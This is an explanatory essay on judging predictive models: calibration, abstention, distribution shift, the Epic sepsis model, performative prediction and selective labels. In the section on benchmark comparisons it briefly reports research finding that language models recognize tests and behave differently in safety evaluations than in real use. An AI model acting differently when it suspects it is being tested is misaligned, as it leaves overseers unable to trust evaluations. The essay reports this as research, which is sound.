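The model's average stated chance of solving a problem was 61.7%, but it solved only 10.3% of them. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% for every problem. But its C-statistic was 0.71, though with only nine successes this is uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction. A mathematician who tried only the 17 problems with a stated chance of at least 75% would have got four solutions, a success rate of 24% compared with 7% for the rest.

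Part of the overconfidence may come from the optimizer's curse, because the model picked the problems it rated highly. The study can't separate this from a general tendency to overrate all problems.

The size and direction of the error vary with the model and the task, so a published calibration result is weak evidence about another use. A company can instead test the model on a few hundred of its own past questions, tabulate stated confidence against how often the answers were correct, as in the lender's table, and recalibrate if the confidence scores rank the answers well enough to make that worthwhile. The company should repeat the test when it changes the model or the wording of its instructions.

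### Abstaining on doubtful cases

If a model's confidence ranks its predictions well, the user can act on the confident ones and leave the others to a person. Papers often call the share of cases that the model decides "coverage", which is a different meaning from the one above. The lender's four groups give these options:

| Loans the model decides | Share decided | Errors | Error rate on those loans |
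|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 160 | 8.0% |
| All except those at 60% | 90% | 80 | 4.4% |
| Only those at 1% or 6% | 80% | 36 | 2.3% |
| Only those at 1% | 60% | 12 | 1.0% |

The percentages in the first column are the recalibrated probabilities of default. Each step down the table lowers the error rate and gives the loan officers more work.

The best threshold for referring a loan to an officer depends on costs. If a review costs $50, a wrong decision costs $1,000, and officers never make mistakes, the lender should refer a loan whenever the chance of error exceeds 5%. The model would then decide only the 1,200 loans with the lowest chance of error. This calculation needs calibrated probabilities. Before recalibration, the predicted chance of error on the loans the model flagged was 20%, while the true figure was 40%. If the lender picks the threshold using these 2,000 loans, it needs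 fresh ones to measure the resulting error rate.

Conformal prediction offers another way to abstain. For a yes-or-no outcome, it gives a set that contains "repaid", "default" or both, and the lender can refer the applicants whose set contains both. Those sets can't be wrong, so all the errors occur among the other applicants. If coverage is 95% and a quarter of applicants get two-outcome sets, the error rate among the rest is up to 6.7% (5 divided by 75), not 5%.

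Even a weak language model can be useful if it abstains when its stated confidence is low. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon tried to identify who wrote a text and was right 16.7% of the time. Among answers with a stated confidence of at least 25%, it was right 52.8% of the time. These answers made up 28.7% of the total but included about nine-tenths of the correct ones. Even a threshold of 80% would leave some serious mistakes, since 3.1% of all its answers named the wrong person with at least that much confidence.

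More reasoning doesn't reliably make a model better at abstaining when it should. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite results from AbstentionBench, a 2025 collection of unanswerable questions, showing that training models to reason could make them worse at declining to answer. In their own tests, however, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting.

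Whether abstaining reduces total errors depends on who handles the referred cases. If the lender's model decides only the loans at 1% or 6%, the officers receive 400 loans, on which the model would have made 124 errors, or 31%. Officers who are wrong about 9% of loans overall may be wrong much more often about these, because many of these loans are hard for people to judge too. The lender can test this before changing its procedure by giving the officers those 400 old files with the outcomes removed.

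## Judging whether new cases resemble the old ones

Of the 2,000 loans the lender held back, 1,600 went to salaried borrowers and 400 to self-employed ones. Suppose the model was wrong about 80 loans in each group, which is 5% of the salaried borrowers and 20% of the self-employed. Next year the lender advertises to tradespeople, and half of its applicants are self-employed. If the error rate in each group stays the same, the overall error rate rises from 8% to

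$$0.5\times5\%+0.5\times20\%=12.5\%$$

The model has not changed, and its error rate for each kind of borrower is the same as before. The lender could have calculated the 12.5% before lending to any of the new applicants, because the calculation needs only the old error rates and the new mix of borrowers.

Now suppose the mix stays at 80/20 but a recession begins. Out of every 100 borrowers, 5 lose their jobs and default. The model expected them to repay, and in an ordinary year they would have, so the error rate rises from 8% to 13%. The applications look the same as last year's, so the lender can't calculate this increase in advance from its files.

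### Three kinds of shift

Researchers sort distribution shifts by what changes and what stays the same. Statisticians call a feature a "covariate", and "label" is a common word for a recorded outcome.

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of features, $P(X)$ | The chance of each outcome for given features, $P(Y\mid X)$ | More applicants are self-employed |
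| Label shift | The share of each outcome, $P(Y)$ | The features typical of each outcome, $P(X\mid Y)$ | A flu epidemic, in which more patients have flu but their symptoms are the usual ones |
| Concept shift | The chance of each outcome for given features, $P(Y\mid X)$ | Possibly the mix of features | A recession |

Real changes are often mixtures. The tradespeople who answer the advertisement may have more debt than the self-employed borrowers in the old files, and 20% would then be the wrong error rate for them. If the files record debts, the lender can correct for this by dividing its groups further by debt. If the difference is something the files don't record, such as how many customers a plumber has, the lender can't distinguish it from a concept shift.

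### Reweighting the old cases

The calculation with two groups is a special case of importance weighting. Each old case counts more or less according to how much commoner its kind is in the new population:

$$R_{\text{new}}(f)=\mathbb E_{\text{old}}\big[w(X)\,\ell(f(X),Y)\big],\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

A salaried borrower's weight is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and a self-employed borrower's is 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The 160 errors then count as $80\times0.625+80\times2.5=250$, which is 12.5% of 2,000.

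The formula is exact if two conditions hold. First, people with the same features must have the same chance of default in both populations, which isn't true in the recession example. Second, every kind of case in the new population must also occur in the old one. If the lender has always refused people whose debts exceed a year's income, it has no outcomes for them, and $p_{\text{old}}(x)$ is zero, so reweighting the 10,000 loans can't give the model's error on all 25,000 applicants. The first condition may also fail for these applicants, because a loan officer may have refused some of them for reasons not recorded in the file.

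The lender also has to know the weights. With many features, it can estimate them by mixing equal numbers of old and new applications and fitting a second model to tell them apart. If 3 out of 4 applications of a certain kind are new, that kind has a weight of 3. This doesn't require outcomes, so the lender can do it on the day the applications arrive. If the second model does no better than guessing, the lender has some evidence that the mix of recorded features hasn't changed much, though this check would miss the recession.

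Large weights make the estimate less precise. At a 50/50 mix, the 95% range around 12.5% is about ±2.0 points, compared with ±1.2 around the original 8%. If only 20 of the 2,000 held-back loans had gone to self-employed borrowers, the range would be almost ±9 points, because half of the estimate would depend on those 20 loans.

For label shift the weights depend on the outcome instead of the features, and Zachary Lipton and colleagues showed in 2018 how to find them without any new outcomes. The lender's bolder model catches 60% of defaulters and wrongly flags 4.4% of good borrowers. If a share $q$ of new applicants would default, it flags a share of about

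$$0.6\,q+0.044\,(1-q)$$

If the model flags 15.6% of applicants, then $q$, the share who will default, must be 20%, and the model's error rate should be 11.6%. But this is correct only if next year's defaulters look like last year's. A recession that made people with clean credit records default would raise the error rate but hardly change the share of applicants flagged.

### Why no model is simply "validated"

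Hospitals have tested many prediction models on patients from places other than where the models were developed, which medical researchers call external validation. Van Calster and colleagues, who object to calling any model "validated", give three reasons to expect the results to vary.

First, patients differ. Researchers tested one model that predicts deaths from COVID-19 in hospital on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. On average, there were 0.65 deaths for each death it predicted. For a new group of patients, the 95% prediction interval for this ratio ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so the model might predict about four times as many deaths as occur, or only about half as many.

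A model can also look worse on a new group of people when each of its probabilities is still correct. In the earlier table of four recalibrated probabilities, the bolder model had a C-statistic of 0.90. If a new branch had no borrowers with a 1% risk, the safest group, the C-statistic would fall to 0.81, because the remaining borrowers are more alike and harder to rank. A study of 104 models for heart disease found a median C-statistic of 0.76 in the original data and 0.64 in new data. Van Calster and colleagues attribute about a third of the drop to the new patients being more alike. The reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* describes a more serious failure. The Wells score, which doctors developed to detect blood clots in the legs of outpatients, was only slightly better than chance for patients already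 in hospital.

The second reason is that measurements differ. A neural network for detecting hip fractures in X-rays had a C-statistic of 0.78 on a random test set. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, weight, pain and other traits, the C-statistic fell to 0.67. When they also matched the type of scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, hardly better than guessing. Much of the network's apparent accuracy had come from signs of how the hospital handled patients already suspected of having a fracture. Even more careful measurements can make predictions worse if the developers fitted the model to careless ones.

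The third reason is that patients and measurements change over time. Models of kidney injury fitted to US veterans' records from 2003 kept ranking patients about equally well until 2012, but increasingly overestimated their risk. As with EuroSCORE, someone who monitored only the ranking would have missed the problem.

Despite these differences, an interval like the one for the COVID-19 model can still estimate in advance how well a model will perform at the next hospital. This assumes hospitals are exchangeable, as earlier sections assumed of loans, so the sample size is the 24 hospitals, not the number of patients. Van Calster and colleagues recommend testing a model on local patients before using it in a new place, and cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases with the rarer outcome. For a lender with 1 default in 10 loans, that means 1,000 to 2,000 completed loans from the new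 branch, which may take years to collect.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to hospitals, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), by Andrew Wong and colleagues, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The model's C-statistic was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays and caught 33% of the patients with sepsis, missing the other 67%. That was better than chance, since random alerts at the same rate would have caught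 about 18%, but only about one alert in eight was right.

Part of the discrepancy came from the definition of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the team said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A hospital could therefore have confirmed Epic's figure and still been unable to rely on the alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists C-statistics from elsewhere that range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

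Epic released a second version in November 2022. As *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains, this version learns from each hospital's own records and predicts a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems after they had started using it. To compare the systems, the researchers set each alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

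| Health system | Visits with sepsis | C-statistic | Score needed for an alert | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The first version, running in the background on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84, so the new one is better. But the hospitals' thresholds differ so much that Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases using Emory's. The C-statistic also doesn't show how many alerts will be false. The new version ranked patients best at MetroHealth, but four out of five patients it flagged there didn't have sepsis, partly because sepsis was rare.

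The 60% figure excludes patients who became septic in the first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model gives no reliable score for them. They made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases.

Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at finding sepsis that begins before patients reach the hospital, which was more common at Emory and MetroHealth. They can't say how an untuned version would have performed, because all four systems had tuned the model to their own past patients. The 2026 results are therefore good evidence for a hospital that also tunes the model to its own patients and then tests it locally, but weaker evidence for one that uses it without either step.

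### Models that are equal on the test

Two models with the same test score can perform quite differently in a new population. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google called the cause underspecification. Many models do equally well on the training data and the test, and the learning algorithm returns one of them for reasons unrelated to how it will be used.

One example is an epidemic. In the simplest standard model, the early growth rate is the rate of new infections per infected person minus the recovery rate. An infection rate of 0.5 a day and a recovery rate of 0.3 give the same early growth as rates of 0.3 and 0.1, so early case counts can't distinguish them. But about 68% of people eventually catch the disease with the first pair of rates, compared with about 94% with the second.

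D'Amour and colleagues trained sets of neural networks that were identical except for the random numbers used in training. Image classifiers had nearly the same accuracy on the ordinary test but varied much more on pixelated pictures. Networks that detected eye disease did about equally well on familiar photographs but differed on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. A larger version of the ordinary test wouldn't have shown which network to choose for the unfamiliar pictures.

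The same could happen to the lender if the borrowers in one postcode were nearly all employees of a single factory. A model that relies on the postcode and one that relies on the employer would make the same predictions for the old loans, but their predictions would differ once the factory's workers began to move elsewhere. The lender can look for this by fitting several equally good models and comparing their predictions for new applicants, since whenever two models disagree, one of them is wrong. If two models disagree on 24% of new applications, their error rates add up to at least 24%, so at least one model is wrong on 12% or more. This check requires no outcomes for the new applicants and no assumptions about the shift. Agreement proves much less, because both models can be wrong about the same applications.

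Language models with nearly equal benchmark scores can also perform differently at real work, although they differ in far more than random numbers. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index, which Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead with nearly tied scores. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%, and none of the six met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees.

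A combined index can hide differences. For an earlier pair, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable led 167 to 164 in software. That pair tied at 65% on Epoch AI's work tasks in October. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) adds that benchmarks are often limited to easily graded tasks, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Both comparisons use one organization's tasks, so another company might find a different gap or the reverse order. Language models can also recognize tests and interpret their purpose. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use.

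### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

The lender will have next year's applications long before it knows who repays. Several methods are designed to estimate a model's accuracy from such unlabelled cases.

Saurabh Garg and colleagues proposed one of the best known in 2022. It uses the model's confidence, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability it gives to its own prediction. The lender would:

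1. Sort the held-back loans by confidence.
2. Find the threshold below which 8% of them fall, to match the model's 8% error rate.
3. Count how many new applications fall below the same threshold. If it is 14%, the estimated error rate is 14%.

The method requires only that the share of loans below the threshold continue to match the share the model gets wrong, even if they aren't the same loans. In tests on image and text datasets, Garg and colleagues found their estimates two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

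They also proved that no method can work for every shift. Someone who could determine any model's accuracy on the new population without outcomes could compare all possible models and pick the most accurate. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best model for the new population, which nobody can do from features alone if the relation between features and outcomes may have changed arbitrarily. In the recession, applications and confidence stay the same, so the estimate stays at 8% while the error rate rises to 13%.

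Later methods depend on other assumptions. Christina Baek and colleagues noticed in 2022 that, for many shifts, plotting neural networks' accuracy on new cases against their accuracy on old ones gives close to a straight line, and that plotting the rates at which pairs of networks agree gives nearly the same line. Agreement can be measured without knowing outcomes, so an analyst can use it to find the line, then estimate a network's accuracy on new cases from its accuracy on old ones. But the straight-line pattern doesn't hold for all shifts, and checking it directly requires outcomes for the new cases.

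Elan Rosenfeld and Garg took a more cautious approach in 2023. They train a critic, a second model that agrees with the first on old cases as far as possible and disagrees with it on new ones as much as possible. Suppose the critic disagrees with the lender's model on 2% of old loans and 9% of new applications. The limit on the new error rate is then

$$8\%+(9\%-2\%)=15\%$$

plus an allowance for sampling. The limit is valid if the true outcomes depart from the model's predictions no more sharply than the critic's do. Rosenfeld and Garg found that this held in practically all their experiments. It is more plausible for photographs, where a cat remains a cat in poor light, than for loans, where the same person may repay in one year and default in the next.

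These estimates can still serve as warnings. If the estimated error jumps from 8% to 14%, the lender has reason to have officers examine more applications. An estimate that stays at 8% is much less reassuring, because a concept shift may not change the features.

### Ranges for a changed population

A shift also affects the ranges that split conformal prediction produces from held-back errors. In the earlier example, the lender's 90% ranges contained the losses of 95% of salaried borrowers and 70% of self-employed ones. If new borrowers are half salaried and half self-employed, overall coverage falls to 82.5%.

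Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 how to restore it under covariate shift. The lender weights each held-back error as in the reweighting above and adds the new applicant's weight to the total. It then chooses the smallest half-width for which the held-back errors no larger than it carry at least 90% of the total weight. The method still works with any model, provided the weights are correct. If an applicant is so unusual that her own weight exceeds 10% of the total, no half-width meets the condition and the range is unlimited, which is sensible when the old loans contain almost nobody like her.

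If concept shift changes the outcome of at most 5 in 100 loans, coverage can fall by at most 5 points, so a 95% range would still have at least 90% coverage. The 5 in 100 is an assumption about the economy that the lender can't calculate from the old loans.

Where outcomes arrive quickly, the range can adjust itself. In a method that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published in 2021, the permitted miss rate changes after every case:

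$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{miss}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the last range missed the outcome and 0 otherwise. With a 10% target and a step size of 0.005, each miss lowers the permitted rate by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next range, and each hit raises it by 0.05 points. Over 10,000 cases, the average miss rate is within 1.8 points of 10%, however the population changes. A forecaster of tomorrow's electricity demand can use this method because each outcome is known within a day. A lender that waits three years for each outcome would not start widening its ranges until long after a recession had begun. Even for the forecaster, the guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the miss rate in a given month can be well above 10%.

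### Evaluating over every population considered possible

The proposal that Dominitz and Manski take from Wald builds such changes into the choice of a method. It has these steps:

1. List every pair of populations considered possible, one that generated the data and one that the decisions will concern. Each pair is called a state.
2. For each state, imagine drawing many training samples. Apply the whole procedure to each, from fitting to decision, and average the losses.
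3. Subtract the loss of the best decision for someone who knew the state. The difference is the procedure's regret.
4. Choose the procedure whose largest regret over all states is smallest.

As a formula, the choice solves

$$\min_{c}\ \max_{s}\ \Big(\mathbb E_s\big[L(c(\psi),s)\big]-\min_{d}L(d,s)\Big)$$

where $\psi$ is the training sample, $c$ is a procedure that turns it into a decision, $s$ is a state, $L$ is the loss, and $d$ is any available decision. The analyst could average over states instead, but would need a probability for each. Dominitz and Manski prefer the largest regret because a procedure that keeps it small is never far from the best decision in any state on the list.

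The lender has 20 completed loans to applicants with one particular kind of file. With the earlier costs of 10 for a default and 1 for refusing a good borrower, lending is the better choice if fewer than 1 in 11 such applicants would default. The lender's rule is to lend if at most one of the 20 defaulted. If the future default rate equals the past one, the worst case for this rule is a rate of about 5%. The lender should then lend, but 26% of the time it will see two or more defaults and refuse. Each refusal costs 0.45 more on average than lending, so the average regret is 0.12 per applicant.

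If the future rate can differ from the past one by up to 5 percentage points, the worst case becomes a past rate of about 7.5% and a future rate of about 2.5%. The lender then refuses 45% of the time, and each refusal costs 0.73 more than lending would, so the regret is 0.33. A cross-validated score on the 20 loans would be the same under both assumptions. The regret calculation shows, before the lender acts, how much the decision depends on the future resembling the past.

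This example has two unknown rates, so a computer can try every combination on a fine grid. Twenty yes-or-no features produce about a million kinds of file, each with its own past and future rate. The analyst has to restrict how much the rates may vary between similar files, and the answer depends on that restriction. Dominitz and Manski discuss a model of blocked heart arteries that used over 16,000 features from almost 250,000 emergency visits, and say their method is "not currently computationally tractable" for such cases.

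A reviewer objected that machine learning, despite its lack of rigour, has produced breakthroughs that would have been unimaginable 15 years earlier. Dominitz and Manski reply that these came mainly from more data, faster computers and new methods, and that they see no reason to credit tests on held-back data. I think they dismiss the tests too quickly, because researchers decided which of the new methods to keep largely by comparing test scores.

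Moritz Hardt has defended benchmarks on similar grounds, arguing that their main scientific product is a ranking of models, not a measurement of accuracy. A ranking can help someone choose a model even if the scores are wrong. The experiments by Recht and colleagues support his view, since the order of the models hardly changed on the new photographs.

However, a ranking may not survive a change in the mix of cases. Suppose the lender has a second model that errs on 8% of salaried borrowers and 10% of self-employed ones:

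| Share of self-employed applicants | First model's error | Second model's error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.0% | 8.4% |
| 30% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 9.0% |

The first model is more accurate in the test on old loans, but the second is more accurate once more than 23% of applicants are self-employed. If the lender considers every share from 20% to 50% possible, the first model could be up to 3.5 points less accurate than the second, while the second could be at most 0.4 points less accurate than the first. This small version of Dominitz and Manski's calculation takes a few minutes and favours the second model. It accounts for a recession only if someone includes one among the possibilities.

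## Why results seen after acting are not assurance beforehand

Instead of listing possible futures, the lender could put its model to work and count the mistakes three years later. Outcomes from real use may seem to be the best evidence anyone could have. The argument that they can't replace assurance beforehand has four steps:

1. By the time an outcome arrives, the decision maker has already paid for any error.
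2. A run of successes is weak evidence that failures are rare.
3. The people who were right by luck are the ones we still hear from.
4. The next decision concerns a new case.

How much each step proves depends on the decision.

Errors matter most when there is no second chance. A lender that makes thousands of small loans can accept some early defaults and use them to predict later ones. But a patient deciding on a risky operation will see only one outcome, and will have no later decision to apply it to.

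One outcome also tells us little about whether a decision was sensible. Given the lender's earlier costs, lending to someone with a 30% risk of default is a mistake, but 7 times out of 10 the borrower will repay and the loan will look like good judgement. *Can a Predicted Future Still Be an Open Future?* (Esposito, Hofmann and Coloni, 2024) makes a similar point about forecasts in general. A forecaster may calculate a probability of 37% or 71%, but the event either happens or does not.

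A run of successes is weak evidence that a model rarely fails. If a model fails independently with probability $p$ on each case, the chance of 100 successes in a row is $(1-p)^{100}$. At a failure rate of 3% this is still about 5%, so 100 cases without a failure are compatible with a rate near 3%. More generally, $n$ cases without a failure are compatible with a rate of about $3/n$.

Whether that is good enough depends on the stakes. Our lender breaks even at a default rate of 1 in 11. At that rate it would see 100 repaid loans in a row only about once in 14,000 tries, so the run is strong evidence that its true rate is lower. If a failure cost 1,000 times as much as a success earned, the break-even rate would be about 0.1%. We would then need about 3,000 successes in a row to be as sure that the rate is below 0.1% as 100 successes make us that it is below 3%. The calculation also assumes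 that cases are independent, but loans repaid during the same boom share its conditions, so a hundred of them are little evidence about defaults in a slump.

Luck is a bigger problem when many people are trying. Suppose 1,000 people forecast each year whether share prices will rise, and all of them toss a coin. After ten years, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them has been right every time. If ten of the 1,000 instead have skill and are right 80% of the time, the chance rises only to 88%. A perfect record by someone in the group is therefore poor evidence that anyone can forecast. The same record would be much better evidence if we had picked that forecaster at the start, because a skilled forecaster is 110 times as likely as a coin-tosser to be right ten years in a row. As with trading rules, a survivor's record means little unless we know how many people started, which is hard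 to find out because forecasters who fail tend to stop advertising.

The part of Hume's problem left unresolved earlier is the assumption that new cases come from the same population as the old ones. Rona-Tas (2020), in *Predicting the Future*, objects on this ground that predictive algorithms can only project past patterns onto the future. The objection is correct, but it applies equally to tests on held-back data and to results from use.

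The lender acted on the predictions, and its actions hid some outcomes and may have changed others. Without these effects, results from use would be at least as good as a test, because they are more recent and come from real lending decisions. They could then serve as ex ante assurance for the next round of loans.

### Outcomes that a refusal hides

The lender refused 15,000 of its 25,000 applicants and will never learn whether they would have repaid. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) describes this general difficulty, using bail as its example. A court finds out whether a defendant fails to return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) points out that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision system that people want to improve.

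Results from use therefore let a lender correct a mistaken decision to keep lending, but not a mistaken decision to stop. Under the earlier rule, the lender refuses applicants with one kind of file if two or more of 20 past borrowers with such files defaulted. If the true default rate is 5%, the lender has a 26% chance of wrongly stopping. It then makes no more of these loans, so no later outcome can reveal the mistake. If the true rate is 20%, the lender has a 7% chance of wrongly continuing, but the defaults will soon mount up and it will notice.

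The Minneapolis Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank, warns that this imbalance may push decision makers to be harsh. A loan officer gets blamed for defaults, but nobody can identify the good borrowers the officer turned away. A lender can also improve its record by refusing more people. If it lends only to the safest tenth of applicants, its default rate will fall even if its model is no better than before at telling good borrowers from bad ones.

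*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that standard corrections for a biased sample, such as reweighting the old loans, often fail here, even when the files record everything relevant. One reason is that loan officers may all refuse the same kinds of applicants, so there are no loans to such applicants to reweight.

### Asthma and pneumonia

An action can also hide what would have happened without it. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones at home. Rich Caruana and colleagues recounted in 2015 that one model had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

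The pattern was real. Doctors knew that pneumonia is especially dangerous for people with asthma, so they usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the treatment brought their death rate below that of other patients. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, use the case to show what can go wrong when all the data come from a period in which people were already intervening. (They describe the outcome as readmission to hospital, but the original models predicted death.)

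Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care, 25% would die at home, and 10% of other patients die. A model fitted to the records would give asthma patients a risk of 5%. Testing it on held-back records would confirm this figure, because the asthma patients in those records also received intensive care. A larger test set would only confirm it more precisely. If the hospital then sent asthma patients home because of their low predicted risk, 25% of them would die. The hospital would discover the mistake only through those deaths.

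The researchers noticed the pattern in a model with readable rules. A neural network was more accurate, but they decided not to use it on patients because it had probably learned the same asthma pattern and might have learned other dangerous ones that nobody could find by inspecting it.

A model of this kind estimates how likely a patient is to die under the usual care. The hospital needed to know how likely the patient would be to die if treated at home, and the records contained hardly any asthma patients treated that way.

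### Predictions that change what they predict

A weather forecast doesn't affect the weather, but a credit score can affect whether someone repays. Wang and colleagues note that a higher price for a loan, based on a prediction of risk, can itself make repayment less likely. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term performative prediction in 2020 for predictions that influence the outcomes they are about. The true error then depends on the model twice:

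$$R(f)=\mathbb E_{(X,Y)\sim P_f}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

Here $P_f$ is the population of cases that results when people act on the model $f$. The lender's own use of the model causes this change in the population, whereas a recession changes the population whatever the lender does.

Suppose 8% of a group of borrowers would default at the standard interest rate. The lender charges more for higher predicted risk, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds 0.4 points to the default rate. If it predicts 8%, then 11.2% will default. It refits the model, predicts 11.2%, and finds that 12.5% default. With further refitting the prediction settles at 13.3%, because

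$$8\%+0.4\times13.3\%=13.3\%$$

The model is now perfectly calibrated, but the higher interest caused two-fifths of the defaults. Someone who saw only the final figures would conclude that the lender had judged these borrowers correctly. Rona-Tas describes lending as a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which worse customers get worse loans and the model's predictive power grows as a result.

A prediction can also work against itself. Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, gives a simple model of a financial market. An investment fund observes a signal $H$, which has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If nobody acts on the signal, the next price change is

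$$Y=H+\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise with a variance of 0.25. The fund predicts $cH$. A full forecast uses $c=1$, while a cautious one uses $c=0.25$. When investors trade on the forecast, their trades push the next price change in the opposite direction:

$$Y=H-\gamma\alpha cH+\varepsilon$$

The number $\alpha$ measures how strongly investors act on the forecast, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the price reacts. Subtracting the outcome from the forecast and averaging the square gives

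$$\text{squared error}=\big(c(1+\gamma\alpha)-1\big)^2+0.25$$

With Schmitt's value of 1.35 for $\gamma$, the errors are:

| How strongly investors act ($\alpha$) | Full forecast | Cautious forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (passive data) | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 2.07 | 0.42 |

On past data, the full forecast is clearly better than the cautious one. For a signal of 1, the full forecast is 1, but when investors act on it fully, the price falls by 0.35 on average. The cautious forecast is 0.25, which causes less trading, and the price rises by 0.66 on average. A forecast with $c=0.43$ would account exactly for its own effect on the price. Its error would be 0.25 in use, but a mediocre 0.58 on past data.

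Could the fund have worked this out from more past data? Schmitt proves that it could not. Write the price change as

$$Y=\mu(H)+\beta A+\varepsilon$$

where $\mu(H)$ is the expected change without any trades, $A$ is the trade that investors make because of the forecast, and $\beta$ is its effect. In passive data $A$ is always 0, so the middle term disappears and every value of $\beta$ produces exactly the same data. The error in use does depend on $\beta$. With $\beta=0$ the full forecast would have an error of 0.25, and with $\beta=-1.35$ it would have an error of 2.07, but a million years of passive data would look the same in both cases.

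Schmitt means this to illustrate a mechanism, not to provide evidence about any real market. He also proves that the difference between the two errors is small if the actions are small or the outcome hardly responds to them. The problem therefore matters for a large fund, or for many funds using similar models, but someone who trades a few shares can ignore it. As a real example, Schmitt cites August 2007, when many funds with similar strategies failed at the same time.

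### Harmful predictions that come true

A harmful model can look accurate when acting on its predictions changes the outcomes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to patients with incurable cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for patients with the longest expected survival. A model predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But these tumours respond better to radiation, so the patients who lose treatment are those who benefited most from it.

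With invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind, the result could be:

| | All patients treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing: alive after six months | 70 | 70 |
| Fast-growing: alive after six months | 50 | 30 |
| C-statistic of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model ranks patients better because its use has widened the difference between the groups. If the hospital monitored only the C-statistic, it would judge the model a success.

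Conversely, a helpful model can look inaccurate once doctors act on its predictions. Suppose a model finds patients with a 30% risk of a heart attack, and treatment lowers their risk to 10%, the same as everyone else's. The model's predictions no longer distinguish the patients who will have heart attacks, so its C-statistic falls to 0.5. A hospital that withdrew the model for this reason would lose an effective treatment policy. Similarly, if doctors prevent sepsis because of an alert, the alert is recorded as a false alarm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this effect may help explain poor results such as those of Epic's first sepsis model, although they don't estimate how much it contributed.

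Calibration gives a better warning in the radiotherapy example. The model predicted that 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive six months, but only 30% did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is calibrated both before and after it is introduced can't have improved treatment decisions. Either the decisions stayed the same, or they changed only for patients whom the treatment didn't affect.

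Poor calibration after a model's introduction is therefore a sign that something changed, possibly for the better. The usual response, recalibrating the model, would remove that sign. The recalibrated model would predict 30% survival for fast-growing tumours, 30% would survive, and the hospital would go on withholding a treatment that would have kept 20 more in every 100 of these patients alive for at least six months.

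The proofs assume that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one and that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature. Real hospitals are more complicated, so a change in the C-statistic is even harder to interpret there.

### Recovering the missing outcomes

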